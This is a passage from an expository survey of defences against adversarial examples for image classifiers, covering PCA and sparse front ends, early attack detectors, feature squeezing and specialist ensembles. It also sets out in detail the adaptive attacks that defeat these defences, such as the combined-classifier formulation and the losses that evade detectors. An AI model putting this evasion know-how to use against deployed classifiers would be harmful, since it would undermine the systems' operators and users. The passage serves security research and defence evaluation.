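The Princeton defence imposes the same restriction on an attacker. If attacks depended on the last components, limiting them to the first k should have made them far harder. To measure how much harder, Carlini and Wagner trained 26 digit networks of the Princeton design, keeping between 9 and 784 components. All those with more than 25 components were at least 97% accurate. The hardest to attack kept 25, and fooling it took, on average, nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the network that kept all 784.

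PCA did make this kind of network more robust, but it was a poor kind of network to begin with. An ordinary convolutional network with no defence was 99.5% accurate, and fooling almost any such network took more distortion than fooling the best of the 26. A defender who switched to one would gain both accuracy and robustness without PCA.

To test whether PCA helps a convolutional network, Carlini and Wagner projected each image onto the first principal components, rebuilt it, and trained a convolutional network on the rebuilt images. With at least 25 components, the network was 99% accurate but no more robust than one trained on the original images. The Princeton group had likewise found only a marginal gain. In terms of the two-feature example, fully connected networks seem to behave like the classifier with weights (1, 4), and convolutional networks like the one with (1, 0.25). Neither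 group measured this directly, but it would explain both results.

The comparison matters less for data that isn't laid out like an image, such as the 561 phone measurements, where convolution has no obvious advantage. A defender there might reasonably accept losing 2.3 points of accuracy for a 43% gain in distortion. The evidence against PCA as a defence is much stronger on images.

Li and Li applied PCA inside the network, to the outputs of its convolutional layers. A linear classifier for each layer uses the principal components to label the input natural or attacked, and the system accepts the input only if every classifier labels it natural. On ImageNet, the first classifier detected 80% of attacked images without rejecting any natural ones.

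The detector did much worse in Carlini and Wagner's tests, even though they trained it on examples of their attack and did not design the attack to evade it. The first classifier caught 62% of attacked images on MNIST while rejecting 37% of natural ones, and caught 56% on CIFAR-10 while rejecting 40%. The full detector accepts an image only if the classifier at every layer accepts it, so false alarms add up. Five independent classifiers that each reject 40% of natural images would together reject 92%. The full detectors rejected 92% of natural images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, too many for practical use. Carlini and Wagner did not repeat the test on ImageNet, but argued from other work that attacks there are even easier.

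### One photograph at a time

Ordinary PCA takes a lot of computation for large photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of them. Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2019), in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, avoided this by treating the 224 rows of a single photograph as the data set. This gives 224 components for each image and requires no other images.

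Their detector removes these components one by one, starting with the least important, and classifies the rebuilt image each time. It records the point k at which the network's original prediction is no longer its top one, and the probability p of that original prediction at that point. Clean and attacked photographs formed separate clusters when Jere and colleagues plotted k against p. A simple classifier trained on these two numbers distinguished the two groups with about 95% accuracy. Its accuracy still averaged 93% when they trained it on one combination of network and attack and tested it on others. The attacker in these experiments knew the network's parameters but did not try to evade the detector.

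In *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 ImageNet photographs and a wider range of attacks, and judged the earlier results "highly optimistic". They also tried to repair attacked images by removing components from any image the detector flagged until the network's answer changed, then using the new answer. The table gives their results for one network. Detection accuracy covers both clean and attacked images, so guessing would score about 50%. DeepFool is another attack that looks for a small L2 change.

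| Attack | Detection accuracy | Correct label recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.0% | 100% |
| DeepFool, ε = 0.01 | 86.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 82.5% | 55.5% |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 77.0% | 37.6% |
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.03 | 72.0% | 28.1% |
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.1 | 70.5% | 11.1% |

The order is surprising, because the Carlini–Wagner attack is normally much stronger than the one-step fast gradient sign method. Gupte and colleagues suspected that its precision was the reason. The attack searches for the smallest change that works, so it usually stops when the wrong class scores just above the correct one. The correct class is then still in second place, and a slight disturbance puts it back in first. Taking the network's second choice, without any PCA, recovered the correct label for 96.4% of these images. On a second network, the PCA repair recovered 83.4% and taking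 the second choice recovered 71.6%.

Much of the defence's success therefore came from the attack's stopping rule, which an attacker can change by raising the confidence margin κ so that the wrong class leads by more. Gupte and colleagues expected that an attacker who knew of the defence could bypass it, but they did not test this.

*Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) describes a detector with a similar weakness. The detector randomly changes an image's coefficients on the least significant components, assuming that an attacked image lies close to a decision boundary, where a small change can alter the answer. A larger confidence margin would move the attacked image away from the boundary and make it look more like a natural image to the detector.

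### Fully connected networks again

Al-Najjar and Megyeri tested PCA again on the kind of network for which it had seemed to work. They trained fully connected networks with up to four hidden layers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The attacker knew about the projection and ran PGD for 100 steps from ten random starting points, under three norms.

Their main contribution was a better comparison. Reducing an image to 50 numbers might improve robustness whatever the numbers are, so they compared PCA with two other projections to 50 numbers, one learned by the network during training and one random. The PCA networks were more robust than both alternatives under every norm, which suggests that the benefit comes from the directions PCA keeps and not simply from having fewer inputs. The result also fits the account of the linear case, since ordinary training gives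 a network no reason to avoid low-variance directions.

They then added adversarial training under an L-infinity limit. PCA still improved robustness under L2 and under L1, which measures the sum of all the changes, but made little difference under L-infinity. Robustness peaked at an intermediate number of components, most clearly on Fashion-MNIST, so a defender who picks the number arbitrarily may lose most of the benefit.

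Al-Najjar and Megyeri suggested that rebuilding the image after projection would suit convolutional networks, but they trained only fully connected ones. Carlini and Wagner had tried that combination five years earlier and found no gain.

### Sparse and low-rank front ends

PCA is less well suited to an L-infinity attacker, against whom the sum of a linear classifier's absolute weights matters. The smallest successful change under that norm is

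|w·x + b| / ( |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d| )

An ordinary principal component usually draws on most of the image. If a component of length 1 is spread evenly over 784 pixels, its absolute weights add up to 28. If it is spread evenly over only 39 pixels, they add up to about 6.2, so an attacker's small changes to the pixels can have less combined effect on it. Sparse front ends, which describe an image with a few localised patterns, are based on this reasoning.

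Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues used wavelets, a fixed set of small patterns at different scales and positions, in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, a 2018 conference paper. Their front end describes an image by N wavelet coefficients, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. Unlike PCA, it can keep different patterns for different images.

They analysed a linear classifier with random weights. The front end reduces an attacker's effect on the score to about K/N of the original if he ignores the front end. An attacker who knows about it concentrates on the K patterns that survive, and his effect is at most about K/N of the original multiplied by a power of log N, provided the patterns are localised enough. Both results require that the attack does not change which K coefficients are largest. This holds if the smallest coefficient kept is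 more than 2Mε, where M is the largest sum of absolute values in any one pattern.

Marzi and colleagues tested the front end on a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. Without the front end, the attack reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 0%. With the front end keeping 2% of the coefficients, accuracy was 98.6% on clean digits, 97.3% against the attacker who ignored the front end and 94.6% against the one who knew about it.

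This is a much larger gain than PCA gave neural networks, but the task was easy and the informed attack was limited. Marzi and colleagues designed that attack on the assumption that it would not change which coefficients survived. When the front end kept more coefficients, this assumption failed, and the informed attack became weaker than the one that ignored the front end. They acknowledged that iterative attacks would do better in that range, but did not try any. They considered the assumption approximately true at 2%, but an attack that deliberately changes which coefficients survive would be a better test there too.

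Awasthi and colleagues used low-rank projection to prove robustness for neural networks. According to Al-Najjar and Megyeri, this 2020 method combines a sparse form of PCA with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. A larger majority or stronger noise increases the size of the L2 change that provably cannot alter the result, but strong noise also makes the input hard to classify.

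Projection eases this difficulty because the noise can be added only to the components the classifier uses. Random noise of standard deviation σ has a typical length of 28σ across 784 pixels but only 5σ across 25 components. The proof still covers changes to the whole image, because a projection never makes a change longer. Awasthi and colleagues extended the guarantee to L-infinity changes. The sparse components should help against these because they limit the combined effect of many small pixel changes.

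Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compared sparse PCA with ordinary PCA. Each sparse component for MNIST uses only about 5% of the pixels. They used 100 to 200 components of either type as input to a small fully connected network, and tested it on MNIST and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and frogs.

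Sparse and ordinary PCA gave almost the same accuracy on clean images, but accuracy fell much less with sparse PCA under L-infinity attacks. With the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1, accuracy on MNIST stayed above 95% with sparse components and fell below 80% with ordinary ones. At ε = 0.2, it was about 70% with sparse components and close to guessing with ordinary ones. The advantage of sparse PCA was even larger under iterative attacks, but slight under the gradient-free Square Attack.

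Steunou and colleagues also derived certificates for linear classifiers by applying the distance formulas above to the combined weights of the projection and classifier. They argue that sparsity enlarges the certified distance under both L-infinity and L2. The L2 claim is doubtful. Ordinary components have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so projecting onto them never makes a change longer. Sparse components of length 1 can overlap, and a change in the overlap counts more than once. The paper's L2 bound is therefore never better for sparse components than for ordinary ones.

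Their experiments on MNIST are consistent with this, since the two types performed similarly under small L2 changes, but sparse PCA had a clear advantage on the aeroplanes and frogs. The L2 tests only went up to a distortion of 0.2, about a tenth of what Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on an undefended digit network.

The L-infinity result is more convincing because the experiments match the mathematics. But Steunou and colleagues compared sparse PCA only with ordinary PCA, and did not test a network without projection or a convolutional network. Sparse PCA may therefore be the better of two front ends that both do worse than an undefended convolutional network.

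## The first detectors of adversarial inputs, 2016–2017

In late 2016 and early 2017, several research groups stopped trying to classify adversarial examples correctly and tried to detect them instead. Attempts at correct classification had gone badly, and Carlini and Wagner judged in 2017 that no defence had yet achieved it. Detection looked easier because a detector only has to flag manipulated images, not identify what they originally showed.

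Rejecting an input is also useful in practice. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* that a partly autonomous system could hand control to a person when it detects an attack. A face recognition system could likewise ask staff to check someone's identity.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued on theoretical grounds that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. They reasoned that a good enough statistical test would therefore find the difference given enough samples, and concluded that the arms race between attackers and defenders was not inevitable.

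This argument shows only that the examples produced by a given attack differ as a group from the training data. The difference may not be detectable in a single image, and another attack may leave quite different traces.

### Networks trained to recognise attacks

The simplest design gives the classifier an extra class for manipulated inputs. Grosse and colleagues trained an ordinary network to classify digits, attacked it, and then trained a new network on two-thirds genuine and one-third attacked images, with all the attacked images labelled as an eleventh class. They used the fast gradient sign method and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels at a time, choosing those that most raise the score of the wrong class.

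On MNIST, the network flagged more than 99.7% of the images altered by the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.2 or above, and 83.8% of those altered by JSMA. It wrongly flagged about 0.5% of unaltered digits, and its accuracy fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. On a collection of Android apps, some of them malicious, the extra class rarely caught attacks, but JSMA had to change an average of 5.8 features per app instead of 2.3. On this basis, the group claims that the defence either detects attacks or increases the number of features an attacker must change by more than 150%.

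Detection depended heavily on which attack the network was trained on. A network trained only on JSMA images flagged 96.6% of the images altered by the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.275, but one trained only on the fast gradient sign method flagged 9.6% of the JSMA images. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, objects that such a detector needs examples of an attack before it can recognise it, and that the networks in these tests were small and had few classes.

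Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to sort images into clean and attacked. This detector was over 99% accurate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then altered the attacked images a second time to make the detector classify them as clean, but it still flagged all of them.

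When Gong and colleagues applied that second attack to clean images, the detector flagged almost all of those too. They did not consider this a problem, because they wanted to block manipulated images. The detector may have learned to recognise the noise that gradient-sign attacks add, which a second round would only increase. If so, its success against the second attack showed little about how it would handle other kinds of attack.

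Gong and colleagues' other tests support this explanation. They trained a detector on CIFAR-10 images altered by the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.03. It flagged 99.97% of new images altered at the same strength, but only 0.3% of those altered at ε = 0.01. Detectors trained on the fast gradient sign method also did badly on JSMA images, and vice versa, while a detector trained on both did well on both. Gong and colleagues likened the two sets of attacked images to two unrelated datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. There is no reason to expect a network trained on one to do well on the other.

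Metzen and colleagues attached a small detector network to one of the classifier's inner layers to estimate the probability that the input is adversarial. The inner layers represent shapes and textures instead of raw pixels, so they might show an attack more clearly. The group trained the classifier, fixed its weights, and then trained the detector on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and an attacked copy of each.

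The detector was tested on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would score 50%. It scored above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, it scored 85% or more for all but one of the attacks and settings tested, a weak L2 attack on which it did no better than guessing. That failure was due to the detector's training, since a detector trained on a stronger version of the same attack scored 78% on the weak version.

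Of the three groups that trained networks as detectors, this one made the most serious attempt to defeat its own defence. Its adaptive attacker combines two gradients, one that leads the classifier towards a wrong answer and one that makes the image look clean to the detector:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip[ xₙ + α · ( (1 − σ) · sign(∇ₓ J_cls) + σ · sign(∇ₓ J_det) ) ]

J_cls and J_det are the losses of the classifier and the detector, and Clip keeps every pixel within the permitted distance of its original value. The weight σ sets the balance between fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. At σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, the detector did little better than guessing, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. Metzen and colleagues then trained a new detector against this attacker, generating new attacks throughout training. This detector's accuracy stayed above 70% for every value of σ.

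They also considered why tiny changes should be detectable at all. Many different changes to the same image can fool a classifier, and a detector can learn to recognise them only if the attack generates them in a consistent way. The attacks they tested apparently did. The detector would not have learned to recognise changes that an attacker generated in a different way.

### Statistical signs of an attack

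Other groups looked for measurable differences between attacked and natural images. Grosse and colleagues used a two-sample test, which takes two batches of inputs and asks whether they could have come from the same source. It compares them by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With a similarity function k that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones, the squared discrepancy between batches A and B is

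MMD² = average of k within A + average of k within B − 2 · average of k between A and B

If both batches come from the same source, an image from A is about as similar to the images in B as to the others in A, and the discrepancy is close to zero. To judge whether a discrepancy could be due to chance, the tester pools the two batches, then repeatedly draws two new batches from the pool at random and recomputes the discrepancy. If fewer than 5% of the draws give a discrepancy as large as the original, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

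The test reliably detected a batch of 50 digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, and a batch of 100 altered by JSMA. It could not detect even 500 digits altered by an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per image. It became less reliable when attackers mixed their images with legitimate ones. Because the test works on a whole batch, it cannot identify which images to reject. Grosse and colleagues proposed the extra class partly for this reason.

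This test can also flag unusual images that no attacker has altered. The discrepancy from the training data was 0.105 for an unaltered batch, 0.603 for the strongest attack and 1.021 for ordinary digits that had been blurred.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, designed two tests for single images. They started from the common idea that natural images lie on a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. An attack changes the classifier's answer without changing what the image shows, so they assumed it pushes the image off this surface.

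Their first test measures how close an image lies to the training images of the class that the network assigns to it. It compares the values φ(x) in the network's last hidden layer, where images of the same class tend to lie close together. The density estimate for an image x with predicted class t is

K(x) = average over training images xᵢ of class t of exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

A training image at distance σ adds 0.37 to the sum before averaging, while one at distance 3σ adds 0.0001. An image with few close neighbours in its predicted class therefore gets a very low density, and the detector flags it.

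The second test measures how much the network's answer varies when parts of the network are missing. Dropout, a common training method, switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Feinman and colleagues kept it switched on after training and ran each image through the network 50 times. If p₁, …, p_T are the lists of class probabilities from T runs, the uncertainty is

U(x) = average of ‖pⱼ‖² − ‖average of pⱼ‖²

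If every run gives the same probabilities, U is zero. If half the runs assign probability 1 to the digit 3 and the other half assign probability 1 to the digit 8, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5, so U is 0.5. The detector flags images with a high U.

Each test can catch attacks that the other misses. Dropout tends to expose attacks that stop at the decision boundary, where the network is unsure, but other attacks push the image well beyond it. With one such attack on CIFAR-10, only 4% of the attacked images had higher uncertainty than the originals, but 98.8% had lower density.

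A simple classifier that combined both measures scored a random attacked image above a random unattacked one 92.6% of the time on MNIST, 90.2% on SVHN and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. Some of the unattacked images contained random noise, which made the test harder. Feinman and colleagues described the method as independent of the attack, although they trained the combined classifier on examples of the attacks it was tested on. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) cites three studies that found dropout uncertainty useful for detection, but notes that researchers had mostly overlooked how the choice of uncertainty measure affects the result.

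Li and Li described the simplest design in this group in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016). They replaced every pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it, an idea they got from their PCA-based detector, which caught more than 85% of adversarial examples. Averaging cancels much of the fine pattern that an attack adds. Li and Li called the method "overly simplistic", but it restored the correct answer for most of the attacked images.

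### Treating the detector as one more class

Carlini and Wagner tested all of these designs in 2017, along with the detectors and filters that used principal components. To get past a detector, an attacker's image must fool the classifier, and the detector must classify it as natural. Carlini and Wagner combined these two conditions in a single function, G, that behaves like a classifier with one extra class.

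Suppose the classifier has N classes with logits Z_F(x)₁, …, Z_F(x)_N, and the detector gives a score Z_D(x) that is positive when it considers the image adversarial. Then

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i = 1, …, N

G(x)_{N+1} = ( Z_D(x) + 1 ) · max{ Z_F(x)ⱼ : j = 1, …, N }

Suppose the digit reader's highest logit is 12, for the digit 8. If the detector's score is 0.5, the eleventh score is 1.5 times 12, or 18, and the combined answer is "adversarial". If the detector's score is −0.5, the eleventh score is 0.5 times 12, or 6, and the combined answer is 8. As long as the highest logit is positive, the combined answer is "adversarial" exactly when the detector would flag the image.

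An attacker who wants the system to accept a 3 as an 8 can now run the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack on G with 8 as the target. The attack searches for a small change to the image that raises the score for 8 above the scores for the other nine digits and the eleventh class. If it succeeds, the changed image fools the classifier and passes the detector. Evading a detector is therefore the same kind of problem as fooling a classifier, which attackers already knew how to solve.

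Multiplying the detector's score by the highest logit keeps all eleven scores on a similar scale, so one value of the attack's constant c can work for all of them.

The attack on G succeeded on every MNIST image against the separate binary classifier, with an average L2 distortion of 2.31. This was about 13% more than the 2.05 required to fool the undefended network, while the extra class increased the required distortion by 10%. On CIFAR-10, both designs increased it by less than 5%. They also failed there against an attacker who did not try to evade them, since catching 70% of the attacks meant rejecting 40% of natural images.

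Hiding the detector's parameters helped little. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half and trained a network with the extra class on each half. They attacked one network and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same as without the defence, and the average distortion rose only from 5.1 to 5.3.

The detector on inner layers recognised 99% of the images from simple attacks, which agreed with its designers' results. It did much worse against the Carlini–Wagner attack, even when the attack was not designed to evade it. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 28% of natural ones. When they attacked G, they evaded the detector completely. The average distortion on CIFAR-10 rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but people still could not tell the attacked images from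 the originals.

Carlini and Wagner trained their copy of this detector on a fixed set of attacks, so the result does not directly cover the hardened version. But it would still make many mistakes. At 70% accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the share of attacked images it misses and the share of clean images it wrongly flags add up to 60%.

### Attacking the statistical tests

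The two-sample test failed against the Carlini–Wagner attack, even though the attack had not been adapted to evade it. The test could not distinguish 100 altered MNIST images from natural ones, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with all 10,000 test images. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that attacks of this type defeat their approach, but added that these attacks take more computation.

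Density estimation did detect the static attack on MNIST. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty ℓ₂ to their usual loss ℓ:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) ), where ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log K(x′) − η, 0 )

They set η so that the penalty disappears once the attacked image has a higher density than half of the training images. The attack first finds an image that fools the classifier, then adjusts it until the penalty is gone. The attack worked on MNIST, but the average distortion rose to 3.81, a level at which people begin to notice the changes. An estimate from a separate 5% of the training images worked equally well, so the attacker did not need the defender's exact data.

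On CIFAR-10, density estimation did not work even against a static attack. The detector relies on attacked images having a lower density than the originals, but in 80% of cases their density was higher. Feinman and colleagues had found lower density in 92.4% of cases with a different version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which limits the number of pixels changed. That version made much larger changes, with an average L2 distortion of 2.70, which may explain the conflicting results.

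Carlini and Wagner suggested that the method did better on MNIST because it essentially compares an image with its nearest neighbours, which works well for simple digits. The radial basis function networks of 2014 relied on a similar comparison.

Dropout uncertainty was the hardest to evade. It detected 75% of the static Carlini–Wagner attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a version of G that used the uncertainty, U, in place of the detector's score, and it still detected 60% of the attacked images. They traced this failure to the attack rather than to the detector's robustness. The uncertainty depends on probabilities instead of logits, so the eleventh score varied too widely for any single value of c to work.

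They then stopped trying to lower the uncertainty directly. If nearly every random version of the network gives the same wrong answer, the uncertainty will be low anyway. They drew K random versions of the network, fixed the units that each had switched off, and added up the attack's loss over all of them:

ℓ′(x′) = ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′)

Here ℓⱼ is the usual loss for the j-th fixed network. An image that fools enough of these versions will probably also fool the ones the defender draws later. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time, but needed an average distortion of 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, about five times the distortion needed without the defence.

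Because the defence is randomised, the attacker has to fool networks he has not seen, which is much like attacking a model whose parameters are secret. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples that transfer between models need about four times as much distortion as those that do not. The defence therefore made attacks almost as hard with full knowledge as without it. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten defences they tested that was not completely broken, and considered randomisation the most promising direction for further research. Even so, people could not see the changes to the CIFAR-10 images.

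Blurring each image by averaging 3-by-3 blocks of pixels removed 80% of the static attacks on MNIST that only just fooled the network. An attacker who ignored the blur could still succeed by raising the confidence margin, but this tripled the distortion. An attacker who knew about the blur needed no extra distortion. The averaging is the same operation as a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so Carlini and Wagner treated it as the network's first layer and attacked the combined network.

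The table gives the average L2 distortion that their adaptive attacks needed against each design.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 0.169 |
| Extra class | 2.26 | less than 5% above baseline |
| Separate binary classifier | 2.31 | less than 5% above baseline |
| Detector on inner layers | no figure | 0.227 |
| Two-sample test | static attack already evades it | static attack already evades it |
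| Density estimation | 3.81 | static attack already evades it |
| Dropout uncertainty | 3.68 | 1.1 |
| Blurring | no increase | no figure |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that five of the ten defences in the study, which included those based on principal components, added no robustness, three added slightly more, and two helped only on simple datasets. This tally slightly understates the benefit of dropout, because a fivefold increase is not slight and CIFAR-10 is not a simple dataset. Their conclusion makes sense if the test is whether a person would notice the attack.

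The detectors that used a second neural network did worst overall. Carlini and Wagner were not surprised, since an attacker who can fool one network can probably fool two. In their slides on the study, they warned against mistaking the traces left by one attack for properties of all adversarial examples. Most of the early detectors had learned to recognise such traces.

### How to test a detector

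Carlini and Wagner also recommended that researchers test new detectors with a strong iterative attack, because most detectors that catch the fast gradient sign method or JSMA fail against stronger attacks. Researchers should then try to defeat their own defence with full knowledge of how it works. This requires a loss function that is lowest when an image fools the classifier and passes the detector, and that changes smoothly enough for a gradient search to follow.

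The density estimation results had shown that MNIST alone is not an adequate test. Releasing code also matters, because the code for seven of the ten defences was not public and Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those seven, even after writing to their designers.

They also advised reporting the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately. A detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags a natural image, or useless if it flags most of them. At a minimum, they suggested reporting the share of attacks caught when the detector wrongly flags 1% of natural images.

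False positives matter so much because most systems receive far more natural inputs than attacks. Suppose a system receives 100,000 images and one in every 1,000 is an attack. It then has 100 attacked images and 99,900 natural ones. A detector that catches 81% of attacks and wrongly flags 28% of natural images, like the best copy of the inner-layer detector, gives

- 0.81 × 100 = 81 true alarms
- 0.28 × 99,900 = 27,972 false alarms

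Only one in 346 flagged images is an attack. A person who spent ten seconds checking each one would need about 78 hours, and the detector would still have missed 19 attacks.

With the same detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, the detector would give 999 false alarms, and about one alarm in 13 would be real. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of the alarms to be real. Even the 0.5% that Grosse and colleagues reported on MNIST would give about 500 false alarms. A high false-positive rate is easier to accept when attacks are common, or when a false alarm causes only a minor inconvenience, such as having to take a photograph again.

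False-positive rates can also differ between test data and real use. *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a physics study, used only simulated data to train a separate network to tell clean events from adversarial ones. At strict settings, the network wrongly flagged around 20% of clean events. It also flagged some real measurements that nobody had attacked, and according to the study, real clean events may not all behave like simulated ones.

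## Combining several weak defences, 2017–2020

Most of the early filters and detectors stopped some attacks and missed others. If their weaknesses differed, a defender could combine several and hope that each would catch what the others missed. He, Wei and colleagues tested this approach in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017). Their attacks build on those that Carlini, one of the five researchers, had developed with Wagner. They attacked two defences whose designers had chosen the parts to complement each other, and then a combination of three detectors not designed to work together. The attacker always had full knowledge of the defence.

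### Feature squeezing

Digital images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and an attacker can exploit the surplus. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed removing some of it and checking whether the network's answer changes. One of their squeezers reduces the number of brightness levels. To reduce a pixel value v between 0 and 1 to b bits, it computes

squeezed v = round( v · (2ᵇ − 1) ) / (2ᵇ − 1)

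With one bit, every pixel becomes either black or white. If an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, the squeezer sets it back to 0. The other main squeezer, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of a small block around it. A single white pixel in a black area disappears, because most of its neighbours are black.

The two squeezers complemented each other against attacks that did not account for them. On MNIST, an attack that made small changes to many pixels reduced accuracy to 0%, and reducing the images to one-bit colour restored it to 100%. One-bit colour did nothing against an attack that changed a few pixels a lot, but median smoothing restored accuracy to between 59% and 67%.

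A single squeezer is easy to defeat. Xu and colleagues gave the example of an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51. It looks plain grey, but one-bit colour turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants. They therefore used the squeezers only as parts of a detector, which computes

score(x) = max( ‖p(x) − p(x₁)‖₁ , ‖p(x) − p(x₂)‖₁ , … )

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, x₁ and x₂ are squeezed versions of the image, and the L1 distance adds up the absolute differences. Suppose the network gives an attacked image of a 3 a probability of 0.9 of being an 8 and 0.1 of being a 3, and squeezing swaps the two probabilities. The score is then 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, out of a maximum of 2. The defender sets the threshold so that about 5% of natural images exceed it. This detector therefore needs no examples of attacks, unlike the trained detectors.

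The detector caught 98% of successful static attacks on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It did worst against the crude fast gradient sign method, detecting only 21% of those images on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspected that the squeezers work better against small changes than large ones. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), an earlier note on the method, reported 98.8% accuracy on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against static Carlini–Wagner attacks.

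He and colleagues then attacked the squeezers separately and together. Rounding gives an attacker no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same. They therefore followed the gradient of the network without rounding, checked after each step whether the rounded image also fooled the network, and restarted several times from random points. For median smoothing, they treated the filter as part of the network. Against the full detector, they combined the two attacks and kept only images that scored below 0.3076, the threshold that had worked best on MNIST.

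The attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives the average L2 distortion. Colour reduction reduces colour depth to one bit on MNIST and three bits on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour reduction | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median smoothing, 2 by 2 pixels | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, combined in a detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, nearly all the benefit came from colour reduction. An attacker's changes survive colour reduction only if they push pixels across the cutoff at 0.5, and a distortion of 3.86 is enough to move about 60 pixels by 0.5 each. Adding median smoothing raised the required distortion by another 23%. Larger smoothing blocks made attacks easier, and with 5-by-5 blocks, the attack on smoothing alone needed a distortion of only 0.612.

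On CIFAR-10, fooling the combination took less distortion than fooling colour reduction alone. An adversarial image that gets past the detector must receive nearly the same probabilities with and without colour reduction, so it will almost always fool the colour-reduced network too. Colour reduction alone should therefore need no more distortion than the combination, and its figure of 0.945 is probably too high. Without a gradient through the rounding step, the attack on colour reduction had to rely partly on chance, and it seems to have missed smaller changes that would have worked.

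Xu and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They ran the same attack on a different MNIST network, with a much stricter threshold of 0.0029, and it succeeded on 68% of the images instead of all of them. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong digit, the success rate was 44% or 24%, depending on the digit. They also objected that the attack could change pixels without limit. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, it succeeded at most 1% of the time. But they apparently imposed this limit by clipping changes the attack had already found, whereas an attacker who knew the limit would search within it from the start.

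Their other countermeasure was to vary the black-and-white cutoff at random, which cut the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%, with larger changes to the images. In 2018, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* reported that existing attacks could easily get past the joint detector at stronger settings, with minimal visible distortion.

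Squeezing also combined well with adversarial training, at least against a static attacker, who did not know about the squeezing. When PGD changed MNIST pixels by up to 0.4, accuracy was 87.6% with the one-bit filter alone, 14.8% with adversarial training alone and 94.2% with both. The filter restores a black pixel after any change smaller than 0.5.

### An ensemble of specialists

Abbasi and Gagné (2017) described the other purpose-built combination in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*. They had noticed that the fast gradient sign method tends to make a network mistake each class for only a few others. For each digit, they trained one specialist network on the digits it was most often mistaken for, enough to cover at least 80% of the errors, and another on all the remaining digits. These 20 specialists and a generalist trained on all ten digits make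 up the "specialists+1" ensemble.

Every digit belongs to exactly one group in each pair, so ten specialists and the generalist can vote for it. If all eleven vote for the same digit, the system averages their outputs. Otherwise it averages the outputs of all 21 networks, which lowers its confidence and lets it reject the image.

The averaging limits how confident the system can be without a unanimous vote. Suppose the specialists give no probability to digits outside their groups. Ten of the 21 networks then add nothing to the confidence in an 8. If the vote is not unanimous, at least one of the other eleven prefers another digit and gives 8 a probability of at most 0.5. The average is then at most (10 × 1 + 0.5) / 21 = 0.5, so a system that rejects every answer at or below 0.5 accepts only unanimous votes.

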